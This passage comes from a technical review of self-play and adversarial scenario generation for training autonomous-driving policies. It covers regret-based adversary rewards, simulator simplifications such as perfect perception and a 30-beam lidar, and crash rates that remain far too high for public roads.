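or $p$ is below about 9%. A self-trained policy may go when $p$ is 20%, while an adversarially trained one may wait when $p$ is 1%. Varying the copies' goals and driving styles can make self-play less dependent on one convention, and a realistic traffic model can make an adversary less extreme.

Self-play needs no search for attacks, so it can also work on a very large scale. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without human driving data. The policy outperformed earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. No experiment described here compares self-play with ADV-0 under equal conditions, so this success may be due more to the amount of practice than to the absence of an adversary.

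As copies of the policy learn to avoid each other, dangerous encounters become rarer and the policy gets less practice at them. An adversary keeps producing them, but rewarding it for lowering the policy's return can lead it to create scenes that no driver could survive. An alternative is to reward the adversary for regret, which is the best possible driver's return minus the current policy's. If every driver would crash and lose 10 points, the regret is zero. If the best driver could have earned 30 points where the current policy lost 10, the regret is 40. Nie and colleagues mention this approach but use the return alone, and rely on the traffic model to keep scenes reasonable. STRIVE's search for a safe path is a simpler way to check whether a better driver could have avoided the crash.

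### From simulation to the road

None of these teams tested its trained policies or planners on a real vehicle. STRIVE, CAT and ADV-0 began with recorded traffic, and MA2T used recorded camera images as well as CARLA. Recordings provide realistic roads and starting positions, but once the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, the simulator determines what happens.

Several simplifications could affect how these policies perform on real roads. STRIVE assumes perfect perception. CAT and ADV-0 use a simulated lidar. In ADV-0 it has 30 beams and a range of 50 metres, which a car covers in about 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h. Their hostile vehicles are cars, so the policies don't train against adversarial pedestrians or cyclists. CAT and ADV-0 also use only one attacker at a time, and its path is fixed before the drive begins.

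Zhang, Li and colleagues consider their results promising for real driving because the test scenes come from real traffic. The improvement on unfamiliar attacks weakly supports this, but all those attacks ran in the same simulator. A policy can learn to exploit the simulator's braking or sensor model, and changing the opponent wouldn't reveal that. Testing in a second simulator would be an easy next step, followed by tests on a closed track with soft dummy vehicles.

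The policies also crash far too often for public roads. ADV-0's best average result in recorded traffic was a crash in 15.9% of nine-second scenes, or roughly one crash per minute. Nie and colleagues chose scenes with complicated interactions, so ordinary driving would be easier. But a system good enough for the road would already handle most of the situations these policies learned from, and its remaining failures might occur in situations that DenseTNT never generates.
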